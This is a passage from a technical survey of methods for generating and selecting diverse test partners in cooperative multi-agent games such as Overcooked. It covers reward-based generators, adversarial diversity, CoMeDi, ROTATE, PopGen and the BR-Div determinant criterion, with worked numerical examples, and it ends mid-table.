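The weight on the task reward matters most for a test. In HSP it can be 0, so some partners get no reward for a delivery. The reward options for Distant Tomato include a bonus of 10 for adding an ingredient that makes a pot worthless. An ego agent may learn something from such a partner, but a low score with it would be weak evidence of poor coordination. ZSC-Eval's partners always get some reward for a delivery, although with c = 0.1 the difference is small. The similarity between the generators may still give HSP an advantage in ZSC-Eval's tests.

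### Can rewards on events describe real partners?

Wang and colleagues base their generator on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of some reward. They assume that the requirements for deployment partners can be written as rewards and that weighted events approximate those rewards well enough.

Yu and colleagues prove a result that supports the first assumption. For any policy that chooses its actions from the current state of the game, some hidden reward makes that policy one side of an equilibrium. The result is easy to see for a partner that never randomises. Give it 1 point whenever it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, and no other behaviour can earn more. For partners that do randomise, Yu and colleagues add a bonus for unpredictable behaviour and construct a reward that satisfies:

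π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the partner takes action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the total it can expect after that action, and α is the size of the bonus. The partner is more likely to take better actions but still sometimes takes worse ones.

This proof does little to support event-based rewards. The reward it constructs can have a different value for every combination of state and action, so the designer would need to know in advance what the partner does in every state. ZSC-Eval's Overcooked reward has seven adjustable numbers, and the proof gives no reason to think that seven are enough. The proof also doesn't cover partners whose behaviour depends on what happened earlier in the game, which includes anyone who adapts to a team-mate.

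Experiments provide better evidence. Yu and colleagues scripted partners with strong habits and kept them out of training. One of them, in Distant Tomato, put only tomatoes in the pot. With this partner, the HSP agent averaged 277.9 points, while agents from three other methods averaged between 15.6 and 23.3. A weight on an event can express a preference for tomatoes, which training on the task reward alone had not covered.

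The advantage in that kitchen disappeared when the agents played with people. Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. In Distant Tomato, some favoured onions and others tomatoes, and only the HSP agent ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already contained some. But when the volunteers tried to score as highly as possible, HSP averaged 331.6 and 305.9 points in the two positions, while FCP averaged 351.3 and 320.5. The standard deviations were about 60 to 80 points, so the difference means little. Some volunteers did prefer tomatoes, but people who want a high score can give up that preference, whereas the scripted cook cannot. A set of reward weights shows which habits are possible, but not how common they are among deployment partners.

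The menu of rewards omits some habits. In Coordination Ring, the volunteers' main complaint was that the cooks blocked each other, because the two players have to agree on a direction around the ring. This was also the only kitchen where the volunteers ranked another method, MEP, above HSP. With 12 people the result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with how HSP varies what its partners prefer to do and leaves their direction to chance. The menu also omits speed. Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's moves because people disliked playing with a much faster partner. A bonus for standing still may produce an idle cook, but not one who works steadily at a slower pace.

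Linear weights restrict the partners further, because each event is worth the same number of points whenever it happens. A cook with a bonus for taking dishes earns as much from the tenth dish as from the first. No choice of weights can directly reward a cook for fetching a dish only when a soup is nearly ready, although the task reward may encourage this indirectly. The designer can get around this by defining more specific events, but still has to think of the right conditions. For example, Yu and colleagues' list includes a "useful dish pickup", which counts only if no dishes are on the counters and the players hold fewer dishes than there are soups.

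Indirect effects can fill some of the gaps. Wang and colleagues give no partner a bonus for using counters, yet some of the partners they selected for Coordination Ring use them often. This can happen when a penalty on the pot makes a counter the best place to put an onion, as with the onion-fetching cook above. A designer cannot count on such effects, though. Yu and colleagues pooled the scripted and reward-trained partners and measured how far each partner's event counts were from those of its nearest neighbour. The average distance was 0.72 for scripted partners and 0.59 for reward-trained ones in Coordination Ring, and 1.90 and 0.70 in Distant Tomato. These figures show that the generator can miss some very simple habits, such as leaving dishes all over the counters, at least with as few draws as HSP makes. They do not show how many habits it misses, because Yu and colleagues chose the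 scripts to be different.

Many rewards also lead to the same behaviour. Yu and colleagues prove that every policy is optimal for infinitely many rewards, because part of the reward can take any value in each state. They found many near-duplicates among the partners they trained, and keeping them hurt performance. When they kept all 36 reward-trained partners instead of 18, the ego agent's average score with a human proxy fell from 160.0 to 139.2 in one position of Coordination Ring, and from 107.4 to 80.1 in one position of Counter Circuit. Because different rewards can produce the same partner, drawing weights evenly from the menu does not produce an even spread of partners. Duplicates in a test would count the same habit several times, so ZSC-Eval needs a separate step to choose among its candidates.

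### The work of choosing events

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that event-based rewards need careful design by hand and may not fully represent deployment partners. The designer needs to understand the game thoroughly, and it is hard to list every situation that matters.

Every new game also needs a new list. For the football drill, Wang and colleagues allow weights of −5, 0 or 1 on each of passing, catching and shooting, and 1 or 5 on a goal. That makes 54 possible rewards, and the cap of three never has any effect. None of these rewards depends on where a player runs, although an attacker who stays wide needs a different pass from one who cuts inside.

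For Burrito, a cooking game in which players also wash plates and grill meat, Yang and colleagues drew up a new list of nine activities and divided it into three groups of three. Each candidate gets either a bonus or a penalty for every activity in one group and has no preferences about the other groups, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 candidates for each kitchen. No candidate can dislike both washing plates and grilling unless the two are in the same group, and none is neutral about all the activities in its own group. These restrictions keep the set small enough to train in full, but they are design choices, not facts about how people play Burrito. For a third game, from a collection called Melting Pot, Yang and colleagues used the three partners supplied with it.

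The computation is a further drawback. Wang and colleagues say their partners take few resources to produce, which is fair compared with recruiting people, but they still trained up to 194 pairs of agents per kitchen. HSP trains far fewer, yet Yu and colleagues list the computation needed for a varied population as a major limitation of the method.

Both groups suggest automating the design of rewards. Wang and colleagues propose having large language models write them, which might save labour and add habits that the designer had not thought of. But a longer list would still not show how common each habit is among the partners an agent will meet. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating a distribution of rewards from human data. This would address that problem, but it would require recordings of human play, which HSP was meant to make unnecessary.

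## Other ways to generate partners with different conventions

A list of events can miss a convention that matters, such as which way a cook circles a ring-shaped kitchen. Several generators do not use a list. Some look for partners that need different team-mates, others look for partners whose behaviour is easy to tell apart, and a recent one uses a language model to describe possible habits. Researchers built most of these generators to train ego agents, and a partner that is useful for training may make a poor test.

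### Partners that need different best responses

If two partners follow different conventions, the best response to one should do badly with the other. *Adversarial diversity* uses this as a training objective. The designer trains a set of partners, each with its own best response, and rewards high returns within matched pairs and low returns when the pairs are mixed.

Let C(i, j) be the expected return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j. For K partners, a simple version of the objective is:

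maximise (1/K) × Σ C(i, i) − (α / (K(K − 1))) × Σ C(i, j), over all i ≠ j

The weight α sets how much incompatibility counts. In the lever game, partners that pull different 1.0 levers earn 1 in every matched pair and 0 in every mismatched one, so together they get the best possible score. The designer does not need to know that the partners differ in which lever they pull.

Here is an example with invented returns for three cooks in Coordination Ring:

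| | Best response to 1 | Best response to 2 | Best response to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1: clockwise** | 200 | 40 | 180 |
| **Partner 2: anticlockwise** | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| **Partner 3: clockwise, prefers dishes** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The matched pairs average 200 and the mismatched pairs average 80, so with α = 1 the objective is 120. Partner 3 adds little to the set, because the best response to partner 1 already scores 180 with partner 3. Suppose training replaces partner 3 with a cook that follows a third convention, standing still and passing onions over the counter. The new cook scores only 140 with its own best response, but all six mismatched pairs now score 40. The matched average falls to 180 and the mismatched average to 40, so the objective rises to 140 even though the new cook is weaker.

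Rahman, Fosong and colleagues proposed the BRDiv algorithm in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2023). According to *JaxAHT*, BRDiv trains the partners and their best responses together and keeps a matrix of returns like the one above. It is different from BR-Div, the determinant score that ZSC-Eval uses to select partners.

In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2024), Rahman, Cui and Stone extended the algorithm to LBRDiv, which looks for a small set of partners that covers the responses an ego agent might need. In the one-move lever game, ten partners are enough, one for each lever. A partner that pulls lever 1 six times in ten and lever 2 otherwise behaves differently from all ten, but the best response to it is still to pull lever 1, so it adds nothing to the coverage.

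Two other methods from 2023 pursue the same goal by training separate teams whose members play well with each other and badly with members of other teams. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul introduced LIPO in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, and Cui, Lupu and colleagues studied the approach in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*.

The objective doesn't reward differences between partners that leave the best response unchanged. A cook that works at half speed may need the same help as a fast one, in which case adding it to the set would raise the mismatched returns and lower the score. But many people are slow partners, so a tester may well want to include one.

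Another approach rewards partners for being recognisable. In *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023) simulated pairs of robots that tidy a house, put away groceries or lay a table. When they trained partners from different random starting points, most behaved alike, for example by always reaching for the bowl first. Their method, Behavior Diversity Play, trains a second network to identify a partner from a history of states. The partners earn a bonus when the network succeeds, so one may learn to fetch the bowl and another the fruit. But two partners can be easy to tell apart without requiring a team-mate to act differently. For example, a cook that always waits on the left of a pot is recognisable, but its position may not affect anyone working with it.

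### How adversarial diversity rewards sabotage

A partner can lower its return with strangers either by following a different convention or by refusing to cooperate. Suppose all three cooks in the example circle clockwise and divide the work in the same way, but each begins with its own signal, such as two steps to the left. If the other cook does not give the matching signal, the partner stands in a doorway for the rest of the game. Matched pairs still earn 200 and mismatched pairs earn 0, so the objective reaches 200, well above either of the earlier sets, even though all three cooks make soup in the same way.

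In Hanabi, such partners end the game early by deliberately playing cards that do not fit any stack.

A saboteur is a bad test partner, but it would pass ZSC-Eval's check that a candidate can complete a delivery, because it earns a high return with its own best response. An ego agent that does not know the signal will score close to zero, however well it adapts, unless it happens to step left twice, in which case it will score highly by luck. ZSC-Eval's own generator gives partners less incentive to learn sabotage, because it never rewards them for doing badly with unfamiliar agents.

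### Mixed play in CoMeDi

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh addressed the problem with CoMeDi, which they introduced in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023). CoMeDi trains partners one at a time. For each candidate, it finds the existing partner with which the candidate earns the most, and penalises the candidate for that return. It also adds a term for *mixed play*. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, who use CoMeDi as a baseline, write the objective as:

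score(π) = J(π, π) − 0.25 × J(π, nearest partner) + 1.0 × J_mixed(π, nearest partner)

A mixed-play game starts with the candidate and the existing partner. At a random time step, a copy of the candidate replaces the existing partner, and only the reward after the switch counts. If the candidate did irreparable damage before the switch, or settled into not doing the task, the effects carry over and lower the score.

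The following returns are invented. Mixed-play returns are lower than self-play returns because they cover only part of each game.

| Candidate | Self-play | With nearest partner | Mixed play | Score without mixed play | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticlockwise cook | 200 | 40 | 90 | 190 | 280 |
| Cook that stops for strangers | 200 | 0 | 10 | 200 | 210 |

The saboteur wins by 10 points without mixed play. Adding mixed play makes the anticlockwise cook win by 70 points, because that cook can still make soup from the positions in which the stranger left the kitchen.

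### ROTATE and the competence bound

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) also try to keep partners cooperative in *ROTATE*, but they generate partners that target one ego agent's weaknesses. They hold the ego agent fixed while training a new partner to maximise cooperative regret, which is the best-response return minus the ego agent's return. They then train the ego agent with partners drawn evenly from all those generated so far, and repeat the process.

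Regret alone can favour bad partners, even without signals or strangers. In this one-move game, the partner chooses X or Y and the ego agent chooses A or B:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Ego agent plays B** | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the ego agent plays A with probability p. If the partner plays X, the team earns 5 whatever the ego agent does, so regret is 0. If the partner plays Y, the best response earns 1 and the ego agent earns p, so regret is 1 − p. A partner that maximises regret will therefore play Y unless the ego agent always plays A, even though Y is always worse for the team.

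The obvious correction is to add a reward for doing well with the best response:

score(partner) = regret(ego, partner) + λ × J(BR(partner), partner)

In the example, X now scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − p + λ, so the partner prefers X as soon as λ exceeds (1 − p)/4. Wang, Nativi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let R_max be the highest return that any partner can earn with its own best response, and R_min the lowest return that any partner can produce with the current ego agent. A partner that maximises the score satisfies:

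J(BR(partner), partner) ≥ (λ × R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

If R_max is 200 and R_min is 0, then λ = 1 guarantees a best-response return of at least 100, and λ = 3 guarantees at least 150. The proof assumes that training finds the best-scoring partner, but in practice training only approximates this.

This guarantee covers only games played from the start with the best response, so a partner can satisfy it and still be useless in every other situation. Wang, Nativi and colleagues give the example of a robot chef working in a narrow kitchen. It cooks well, but if anyone comes too close, it makes a safety stop that lasts for the rest of the game. The best response keeps its distance and never triggers the stop, so the chef looks fully competent. If an ego agent crowds the chef, the chef stops and blocks the corridor, and nobody can finish a dish. Raising λ by any amount does not help, because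 the extra reward depends only on games in which the stop never happens.

An objective that puts safety first could produce the same chef. Wang, Nativi and colleagues therefore define sabotage as a property of the training objective, not of the behaviour. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can raise its score by becoming incompetent in situations it reaches with the ego agent. A partner is *incompetent* in a situation if even the best possible team-mate could not do well with it from there. For a tester, the reason for the chef's behaviour matters less than whether deployment partners behave the same way. If real kitchen robots make safety stops, an ego agent that crowds them should score low.

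ROTATE removes the incentive by also measuring regret and competence from the middle of games. Half of the starting states for regret come from the partner's games with its best response, and half from the partner's games with the ego agent. The objective also rewards the best-response return from both kinds of state, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. If the partner blocks the kitchen when the ego agent comes close, the best response earns nothing from that position, which lowers the partner's score.

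ROTATE discourages one-off signals by using states from games with the best response. It can replace the best response with the ego agent after the signal has been given. If the partner then cooperates, there is little regret, so a one-off signal produces less regret than a convention that lasts all game would. A partner that resumes work whenever it sees its signal is not a saboteur by this definition, because a suitable team-mate can always recover the game.

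The new objective has a similar guarantee. With Λ = λ₁ + λ₂, and with R_max and R_min now measured over visited states, the best-response return averages at least (Λ × R_max + 2 × R_min) / (Λ + 2). Because this bounds only the average, a partner can still be incompetent in a few rarely visited states. The guarantee also no longer ensures competence from the start of the game, which Stone and colleagues used to define a competent team-mate.

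Wang, Nativi and colleagues tested the change in a small game of five rounds. Two players each choose H, T or S. Matching on H or T earns 1 and choosing one of each earns 0, but if either player chooses S, the team loses 1 and the game ends. A partner that always plays H earns 5 with its best response. If the ego agent opens with T, a partner that keeps cooperating still lets the team earn up to 4, while a partner that responds with S ends the game at −1. Responding with S therefore produces far more regret. In over a third of the 341 possible situations in which the game is still going, partners trained on ordinary regret chose S almost every time. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it. The result is clear, but this game includes an explicit sabotage action.

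Making partners as cooperative as possible is not always best for training. In Counter Circuit, ego agents' performance with unfamiliar partners peaked at intermediate competence weights, but in Level-Based Foraging it kept improving as the weights rose. Wang, Nativi and colleagues acknowledge they have no theory of why competence in the middle of games helps an ego agent learn.

Lauffer and colleagues propose another remedy in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), requiring each partner to be a best response to some team-mate. This rules out partners that nobody could have a good reason to imitate, but a partner can meet the condition and still commit sabotage in situations that team-mate never reaches.

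A tester can use the idea behind both mixed play and ROTATE to check any candidate partner for sabotage. The tester lets the candidate play half a game with an ego agent, then replaces the ego agent with a strong team-mate that has practised from such positions. If the new team still earns nothing, sabotage by the candidate may explain the ego agent's low score, although the ego agent could also have ruined the position.

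### PopGen and semantic diversity

These methods all rely on differences in returns, states or actions. Teiletche and colleagues argue that a person may not see such differences as different strategies, since two cooks can take different routes while both only carry onions. Their method, PopGen, starts from written descriptions, so they call the result *semantic* diversity.

A language model receives a description of the game and writes about twice as many habits as the designer needs, with an estimated probability for each. A second request merges these into a final list. To measure diversity, Teiletche and colleagues convert each description into a vector of length 1 and average the distance between pairs:

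D = mean of √(2 × (1 − e_k · e_l)), over all pairs k ≠ l

Identical vectors have a distance of 0. Nonsensical habits can also be diverse, so a language model gives each habit 0 to 5 points apiece for realism, relevance and specificity. PopGen's lists of 30 habits scored 0.728 for diversity and 12.74 out of 15 for quality. Lists of 30 habits each written without reference to the others scored higher for quality (14.45) but much lower for diversity (0.446).

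PopGen then uses the language model to turn each description into a program that plays the game. A model that can read images checks recorded games for the described behaviour, and another model generates corrections, for up to five attempts. In starting positions not used during correction, the final programs matched their descriptions in 66% of games on average.

The same experiment bears on the suggestion that language models could write behaviour-preferring rewards. Teiletche and colleagues had a model write reward functions for the same habits, then trained partners on them. The partners matched their descriptions in only 43% of games, and each took about 48 minutes to train, compared with 8 seconds to write a program. These rewards were not restricted to weighted events, so the result does not apply directly to ZSC-Eval, but it shows that a reward that looks sensible can produce the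 wrong habit.

To test whether PopGen's partners are useful in training, Teiletche and colleagues paired each ego agent with four hand-written partners that it had not met, in each of four games. In Rendezvous, two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks, for a reward of 2. In Predator-Prey, they can catch rabbits alone or stags together. The other two games are Level-Based Foraging and Overcooked. These are the average returns over five runs:

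| Training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63.4 |
| FCP | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 33.8 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86.3 |
| PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 120.9 |

PopGen has the highest average in every game. Its lead is clear in Foraging and Predator-Prey, but its error bars overlap CoMeDi's in Rendezvous and Overcooked. It also has the highest average with the most difficult partner in each game, although in Rendezvous it beats CoMeDi by only 1.41 to 1.40.

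The Overcooked result depends heavily on one partner:

| Test partner in Overcooked | PopGen | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the pot only | 36 | 11 |
| Fills the pot and starts it cooking | 341 | 81 |
| Fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 |

The partner that fills and starts the pot accounts for about 70% of PopGen's total. Removing this one test partner out of four would reverse the ranking, with PopGen averaging 47 and CoMeDi 88. The returns are not adjusted for how high a return is possible with each partner, so a partner that does most of the task itself can dominate the average.

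Two other features of the test favour PopGen. The test partners are written programs, like PopGen's training partners, though Teiletche and colleagues wrote them without language models and kept them out of PopGen's prompts. The rival populations were also weak in Overcooked. In all 20 self-play policies that the researchers examined, serving soup made up 0% of the recorded actions, to the nearest per cent, and FCP's partners came from the same runs. An ego agent can hardly learn to fill pots for a server if none of its training partners serves. The experiment included no human partners, so it does not show that people have the habits that a language model treats as realistic.

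### The mixed suite in *JaxAHT*

Instead of relying on one generator, *JaxAHT* mixes its sources as follows:

| Game | Hand-written | Trained | Derived from human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 12 strategies of three types | IPPO, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi | Human-regularised reinforcement learning |
| Overcooked | Three cooks with set roles | The same methods | Behaviour cloning from Carroll and colleagues' data |
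| Hanabi | Eight rule-based players | The same methods | None supplied; users are referred to Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies |

The hand-written partners cover behaviours that training tends to miss. Of the 12 foraging strategies, six follow a fixed order, five are greedy and one waits for the ego agent. Training is unlikely to produce a partner that waits, because waiting takes time and earns no reward.

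The foraging partner is based on games played by 180 participants, each of whom was meant to play ten games of at most 50 steps with a program drawn at random from a set. Because the participants never played with one another, the data show how people respond to programs, which may differ from how they would divide the work among themselves. There are also only 1,299 games, about seven per participant, which is little evidence of how any one person's habits develop.

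*JaxAHT* checks the variety of the suite in two ways. It first pairs every partner with every partner's best response, much as BRDiv does in training. The matched pairs generally earn more, but some mismatched pairs also do well, especially among partners trained with the same kind of algorithm. A mismatched pair may also earn little only because the best response is brittle and fails after a tiny change in its partner's behaviour, so *JaxAHT* also trains a network to identify each pair from its recorded moves and plots the network's internal representation of the games. In Coordination Ring, the pairs form largely separate clusters. This is limited evidence of variety, because the network was trained to distinguish the pairs and could have used differences that do not matter for cooperation.

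### Choosing a generator for a test

The generators have different strengths as sources of test partners:

| Generator | What it covers | Competence | Main cost | What the designer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-preferring rewards | Habits that chosen events can express | Some reward for the task, plus a filter | A training run for each partner | Events and weights |
| BRDiv and LIPO | Conventions that need different team-mates | Good with own team-mate, but may sabotage strangers | Training and testing many mismatched pairs | Number of partners, weight on incompatibility |
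| CoMeDi | Conventions unlike those already found | Mixed play discourages sabotage | Extra games for each new partner | Weights on cross-play and mixed play |
| ROTATE | Weaknesses of one ego agent | Bounded on average over visited states | A new partner and best response each round | Competence weights, ego agent |
| PopGen | Habits that a language model can describe and program | No guarantee | Repeated requests to language models | Prompts, choice of model |

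ROTATE's partners are the hardest to use fairly when comparing methods. They exploit the weaknesses of a particular ego agent, so a suite generated against method A will probably make A look worse than an equally good method B. They are more useful for finding faults in a single agent before its release.

BRDiv and CoMeDi do not depend on the ego agent under test, and they can find conventions that nobody thought to list. But they search for the most incompatible partners rather than the most likely ones. If people nearly always circle a kitchen clockwise, a set with one clockwise and one anticlockwise cook gives far too much weight to the rare habit. PopGen tries to address this by requesting realistic habits, but this replaces the designer's guess about human behaviour with one generated by a language model.

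Drawing partners from several sources makes an evaluation less dependent on any one source's bias, though the proportions still affect the result. For their evaluation, Wang, Nativi and colleagues assembled 9 to 13 partners per task from IPPO, BRDiv and hand-written rules, and removed candidates that added no variety. In Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, agents trained with CoMeDi scored about as well as those trained with ROTATE, but much of the CoMeDi agents' return came from playing with the IPPO partners, while the ROTATE agents' returns were more even across partners.

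## Selecting a test set by the diversity of best responses

Even a large pool of candidates can over-represent one convention. Suppose a tester trains twelve partners for the lever game, and ten pull lever 3, one pulls lever 5 and one pulls lever 7. An ego agent that always pulls lever 3 averages about 0.83 over the whole pool, but only 0.33 if the tester keeps one partner for each lever. Training a thousand more partners the same way would not help, because most of them would pull lever 3 too.

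ZSC-Eval's candidates can be just as uneven, since many behaviour-preferring rewards produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore test with a small subset, chosen so that its members need different kinds of team-mate.

### Why compare the best responses?

Two cooks who wait in different places may still need the same help, in which case a test that includes both counts the same skill twice. This can happen when a tester chooses the partners whose own behaviour differs most.

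In *Quantifying Zero-Shot Coordination Capability with Behavior Preferring Partners*, an early version of the ZSC-Eval paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first exclude any partner whose best-response return is below a threshold, because it may be a saboteur. Their ideal test set is *diversity-complete*, meaning that the best responses to its partners include the best response to every partner that remains. Nobody can list every possible partner in a game like Overcooked, so Wang and colleagues instead choose the candidates whose best responses differ most from one another.

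### From event counts to a determinant

Each candidate already has an approximate best response, which is the team-mate it trained with. Wang and colleagues let the two play together and count how often the best response causes each event on a list, such as putting an onion in a pot. The average counts per game form a vector θ. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product of their vectors, and the diversity of a set S is the determinant of its similarity matrix:

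K(i, j) = θ_i · θ_j

BR-Div(S) = det(K_S)

K_S contains only the rows and columns of K that belong to partners in S. For two partners, the determinant is:

(θ₁ · θ₁)(θ₂ · θ₂) − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

For two partners, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that has their vectors as sides. For three, it is the squared volume of the box that has the three vectors as edges, and so on. The determinant is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions, and zero when two of them point the same way.

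Here is an example with three best responses and two events, using invented counts:

| Best response | Onions put in a pot | Soups delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Pot-filler | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed cook | 3 | 1 |
| Server | 0 | 4 |

The similarity matrix is:

| | Pot-filler | Mixed cook | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pot-filler** | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| **Mixed cook** | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| **Server** | 0 | 4 | 16 |

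A tester who wants two partners can now score each pair:

| Pair | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Pot-filler and mixed cook | 16 × 10 − 12² = 16 |
| Pot-filler and server | 16 × 16 − 0² = 256 |
| Mixed cook and server | 10 × 16 − 4² = 144 |

The tester therefore chooses the partners whose best responses are the pot-filler and the server, and leaves out the partner that needs a mixed cook, although it may be the most typical of the three. Maximising the determinant favours extreme best responses, so a test set may contain few partners who need a little help with everything.

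### Searching for the best subset

With three candidates, it is easy to score every pair. But 176 candidates, the number in Coordination Ring, have about 2 × 10²¹ subsets of 15, far too many to check. Wang and colleagues instead draw subsets at random from a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution in which a subset's chance of being drawn is proportional to its determinant:

P(S) ∝ det(K_S)

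In the example, the three determinants sum to 416. A single draw therefore selects the pot-filler and server with probability 256/416, or 62%, the mixed cook and server with probability 35%, and the pot-filler and mixed cook with probability 4%. Wang and colleagues repeat the draw and keep the subset with the highest determinant. Here, five draws would all miss the best pair less than 1% of the time.

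In a large pool, even the best subset may have a tiny chance of being drawn, so repeated draws will probably find a good subset but not necessarily the best one. Two testers with the same candidates may also end up with different test sets. To make their results comparable, they need to share the chosen partners as well as the procedure.

### Why larger sets can score zero

Adding a partner j to a set changes the determinant as follows:

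BR-Div(S with j) = BR-Div(S) × d²

Here d is the distance from θ_j to the nearest weighted combination of the vectors in S. The pot-filler alone has a determinant of 16. The server's vector is 4 units away from the pot-filler's line, so adding it raises the determinant to 16 × 4² = 256. The mixed cook's vector is only 1 unit away, so adding it instead leaves the determinant at 16.

Once the set contains both the pot-filler and the server, their combinations cover the whole plane, so the mixed cook is at distance 0 and the determinant of all three is 0. Any set with more partners than independent features scores zero, however varied its members are.

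Wang and colleagues' list for Overcooked has 13 events if onions, dishes and soups on counters count separately, so no set of more than 13 partners can score above zero. The practical limit is probably nearer ten, because some counts almost determine others. For example, every onion a cook picks up must end up in a pot or on a counter, unless the cook is still holding it when the game ends, and similar rules apply to dishes and soups. The football list has only six events, including goals, so the limit there is six partners.

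For Coordination Ring, Wang and colleagues selected subsets of 2 to 15 partners and found that best-response diversity rose with the size of the set and then fell, with some values near zero. They suggest that the larger sets included partners whose best-response vectors were linearly dependent, meaning that at least one was a linear combination of the others.

The formula also explains why the scores can fall before they reach zero. An extra partner lowers the determinant whenever d is less than 1, even if it adds a habit that the set lacks. If the features are plain counts, a distance of 1 means one event per game, so the set size at which the score peaks depends on the units, and a tester cannot use the peak to decide how many partners a test needs. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that only sets of the same size are comparable.

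### Why busy behaviour scores higher

The formula does not normalise the event counts, so the length of a vector matters as well as its direction. If all of a best response's event counts double, its row and column in the similarity matrix both double, and the determinant for any set containing it quadruples.

Suppose the mixed cook puts 6 onions in pots and delivers 2 soups, instead of 3 and 1. Its score with the server rises from 144 to 576, which is higher than the pot-filler and server's 256. The tester would now choose the mixed cook, although it divides its time in the same way as before and its work still overlaps with the server's.

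Some of this activity may be pointless. A cook waiting for soup can stand still, or it can put a dish on the counter and pick it up again several times. If neither choice delays the soup, both earn the same return and can be part of a best response. However, the cook that keeps moving the dish has a longer vector.

High counts also amplify random variation. Suppose two identical best responses each average 20 onions and 10 dishes per game. In a small sample of games, one might average (20.4, 9.8) and the other (19.6, 10.2). Their determinant would be 256, the same as for the pot-filler and the server.

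Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with BR-Div selection favouring busy partners. In Coordination Ring, the selected partners used the counters more often. They also did so in Asymmetric Coordination, a larger version of Asymmetric Advantages, where they delivered soup on both sides of the kitchen as well. However, a partner that passes things over the counter may really need a different team-mate, so this does not show that the selection rewarded activity for its own sake.

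The features may not have been plain counts, because the plotted diversity values seem too small. In Wang and colleagues' plot for Coordination Ring, the diversity axis runs only to about 40,000. If one best response takes 250 steps and delivers 8 soups per game, and another takes 150 steps and delivers 2, counting only steps and deliveries gives a determinant of (250 × 2 − 150 × 8)² = 490,000. They may have scaled the counts or left out movement, although the published formula does neither. Scaling each vector to the same length would remove the advantage of busy behaviour, but other kinds of scaling could preserve it.

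### Comparison with selection by partner behaviour

To test their choice of criterion, Wang and colleagues selected subsets of the 176 Coordination Ring candidates by maximising either BR-Div or *partner diversity*, the same determinant calculated from the partners' own event counts. The best responses to the subsets selected by BR-Div differed more from one another.

This result is almost guaranteed, because the test measures exactly what BR-Div maximises. The gap is still useful to know about, because if the two methods had chosen equally varied best responses, partner diversity would be a good substitute for best-response diversity. Wang and colleagues also plotted the behaviour of the selected partners in Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages, and judged that those selected by BR-Div covered a wider range. This evidence is less circular, but the plots compress many event counts into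 a few coordinates. It would be stronger evidence if sets selected by BR-Div ranked ego agents more reliably, or better predicted how the agents do with new partners.

Both methods also rely on event counts, which do not record direction. The best responses to a clockwise cook and an anticlockwise cook could have almost identical vectors, so any set that included both partners would score close to zero. The procedure would tend to discard one of the two cooks, even though they need different team-mates.

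### Adding weaker versions of each partner

The selected partners have finished training, but deployment partners may be less skilled. Wang and colleagues therefore look through the saved earlier versions, or *checkpoints*, of each selected partner, and add one that satisfies:

J(BR(early), early) ≈ ½ × J(BR(final), final)

If the finished partner earns 200 with its best response, for example, they look for an earlier version that earns about 100 with its own best response. They add these checkpoints after the selection, so the determinant isn't used to choose them. Using it would probably exclude many of them, because a half-trained cook that fetches onions needs much the same help as the finished one.

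Using half-trained checkpoints as partners varies skill with little extra computation, since the checkpoints already exist. But a half-trained network may be weak in different ways from an inexperienced person. It might freeze in an unfamiliar position, while a person who has just learned the recipe knows what to do but does it slowly. Half-trained partners may also be more familiar to some ego agents than to others, because FCP trains its ego agents with checkpoints of self-play agents.

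Wang and colleagues test each ego agent with 20 partners in most kitchens and 30 in Asymmetric Advantages and Asymmetric Coordination. If each selected partner also contributes one checkpoint, they used the determinant to select 10 and 15 partners respectively. Only the larger number exceeds the limit set by the 13 listed events. Unless they counted further events, every set of 15 would have a determinant of zero apart from rounding errors, and the choice between sets would be arbitrary.

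### Checking diversity with returns and recorded moves

A tester can check a finished test set without relying on a list of events. *JaxAHT*'s return matrix shows directly whether partners need different team-mates, so it can distinguish a clockwise cook from an anticlockwise one even when their event counts are identical.

The drawback is that a full matrix for 176 candidates would need 30,976 pairings, whereas BR-Div needs games only between each candidate and its own best response. The number of pairings matters less when the matrix is used on a finished suite, as in *JaxAHT*. That paper trains each best response for 10 million time steps with a single partner, so some of them may be brittle.

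*JaxAHT*'s second check, the network that identifies pairs from their recorded moves, helps to detect this problem. Unlike event counts, these records include the order of the moves, so the network can learn to recognise direction and timing. For Coordination Ring, the network trained on 48 games from each combination of partner and best response, with another 20 for testing. For the smaller foraging grid, the numbers were 1,024 and 100.

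The three checks have different strengths:

| Check | What it compares | Can it separate clockwise and anticlockwise cooks? | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR-Div | Event counts of best responses | Not if the counts match | High counts, missing events |
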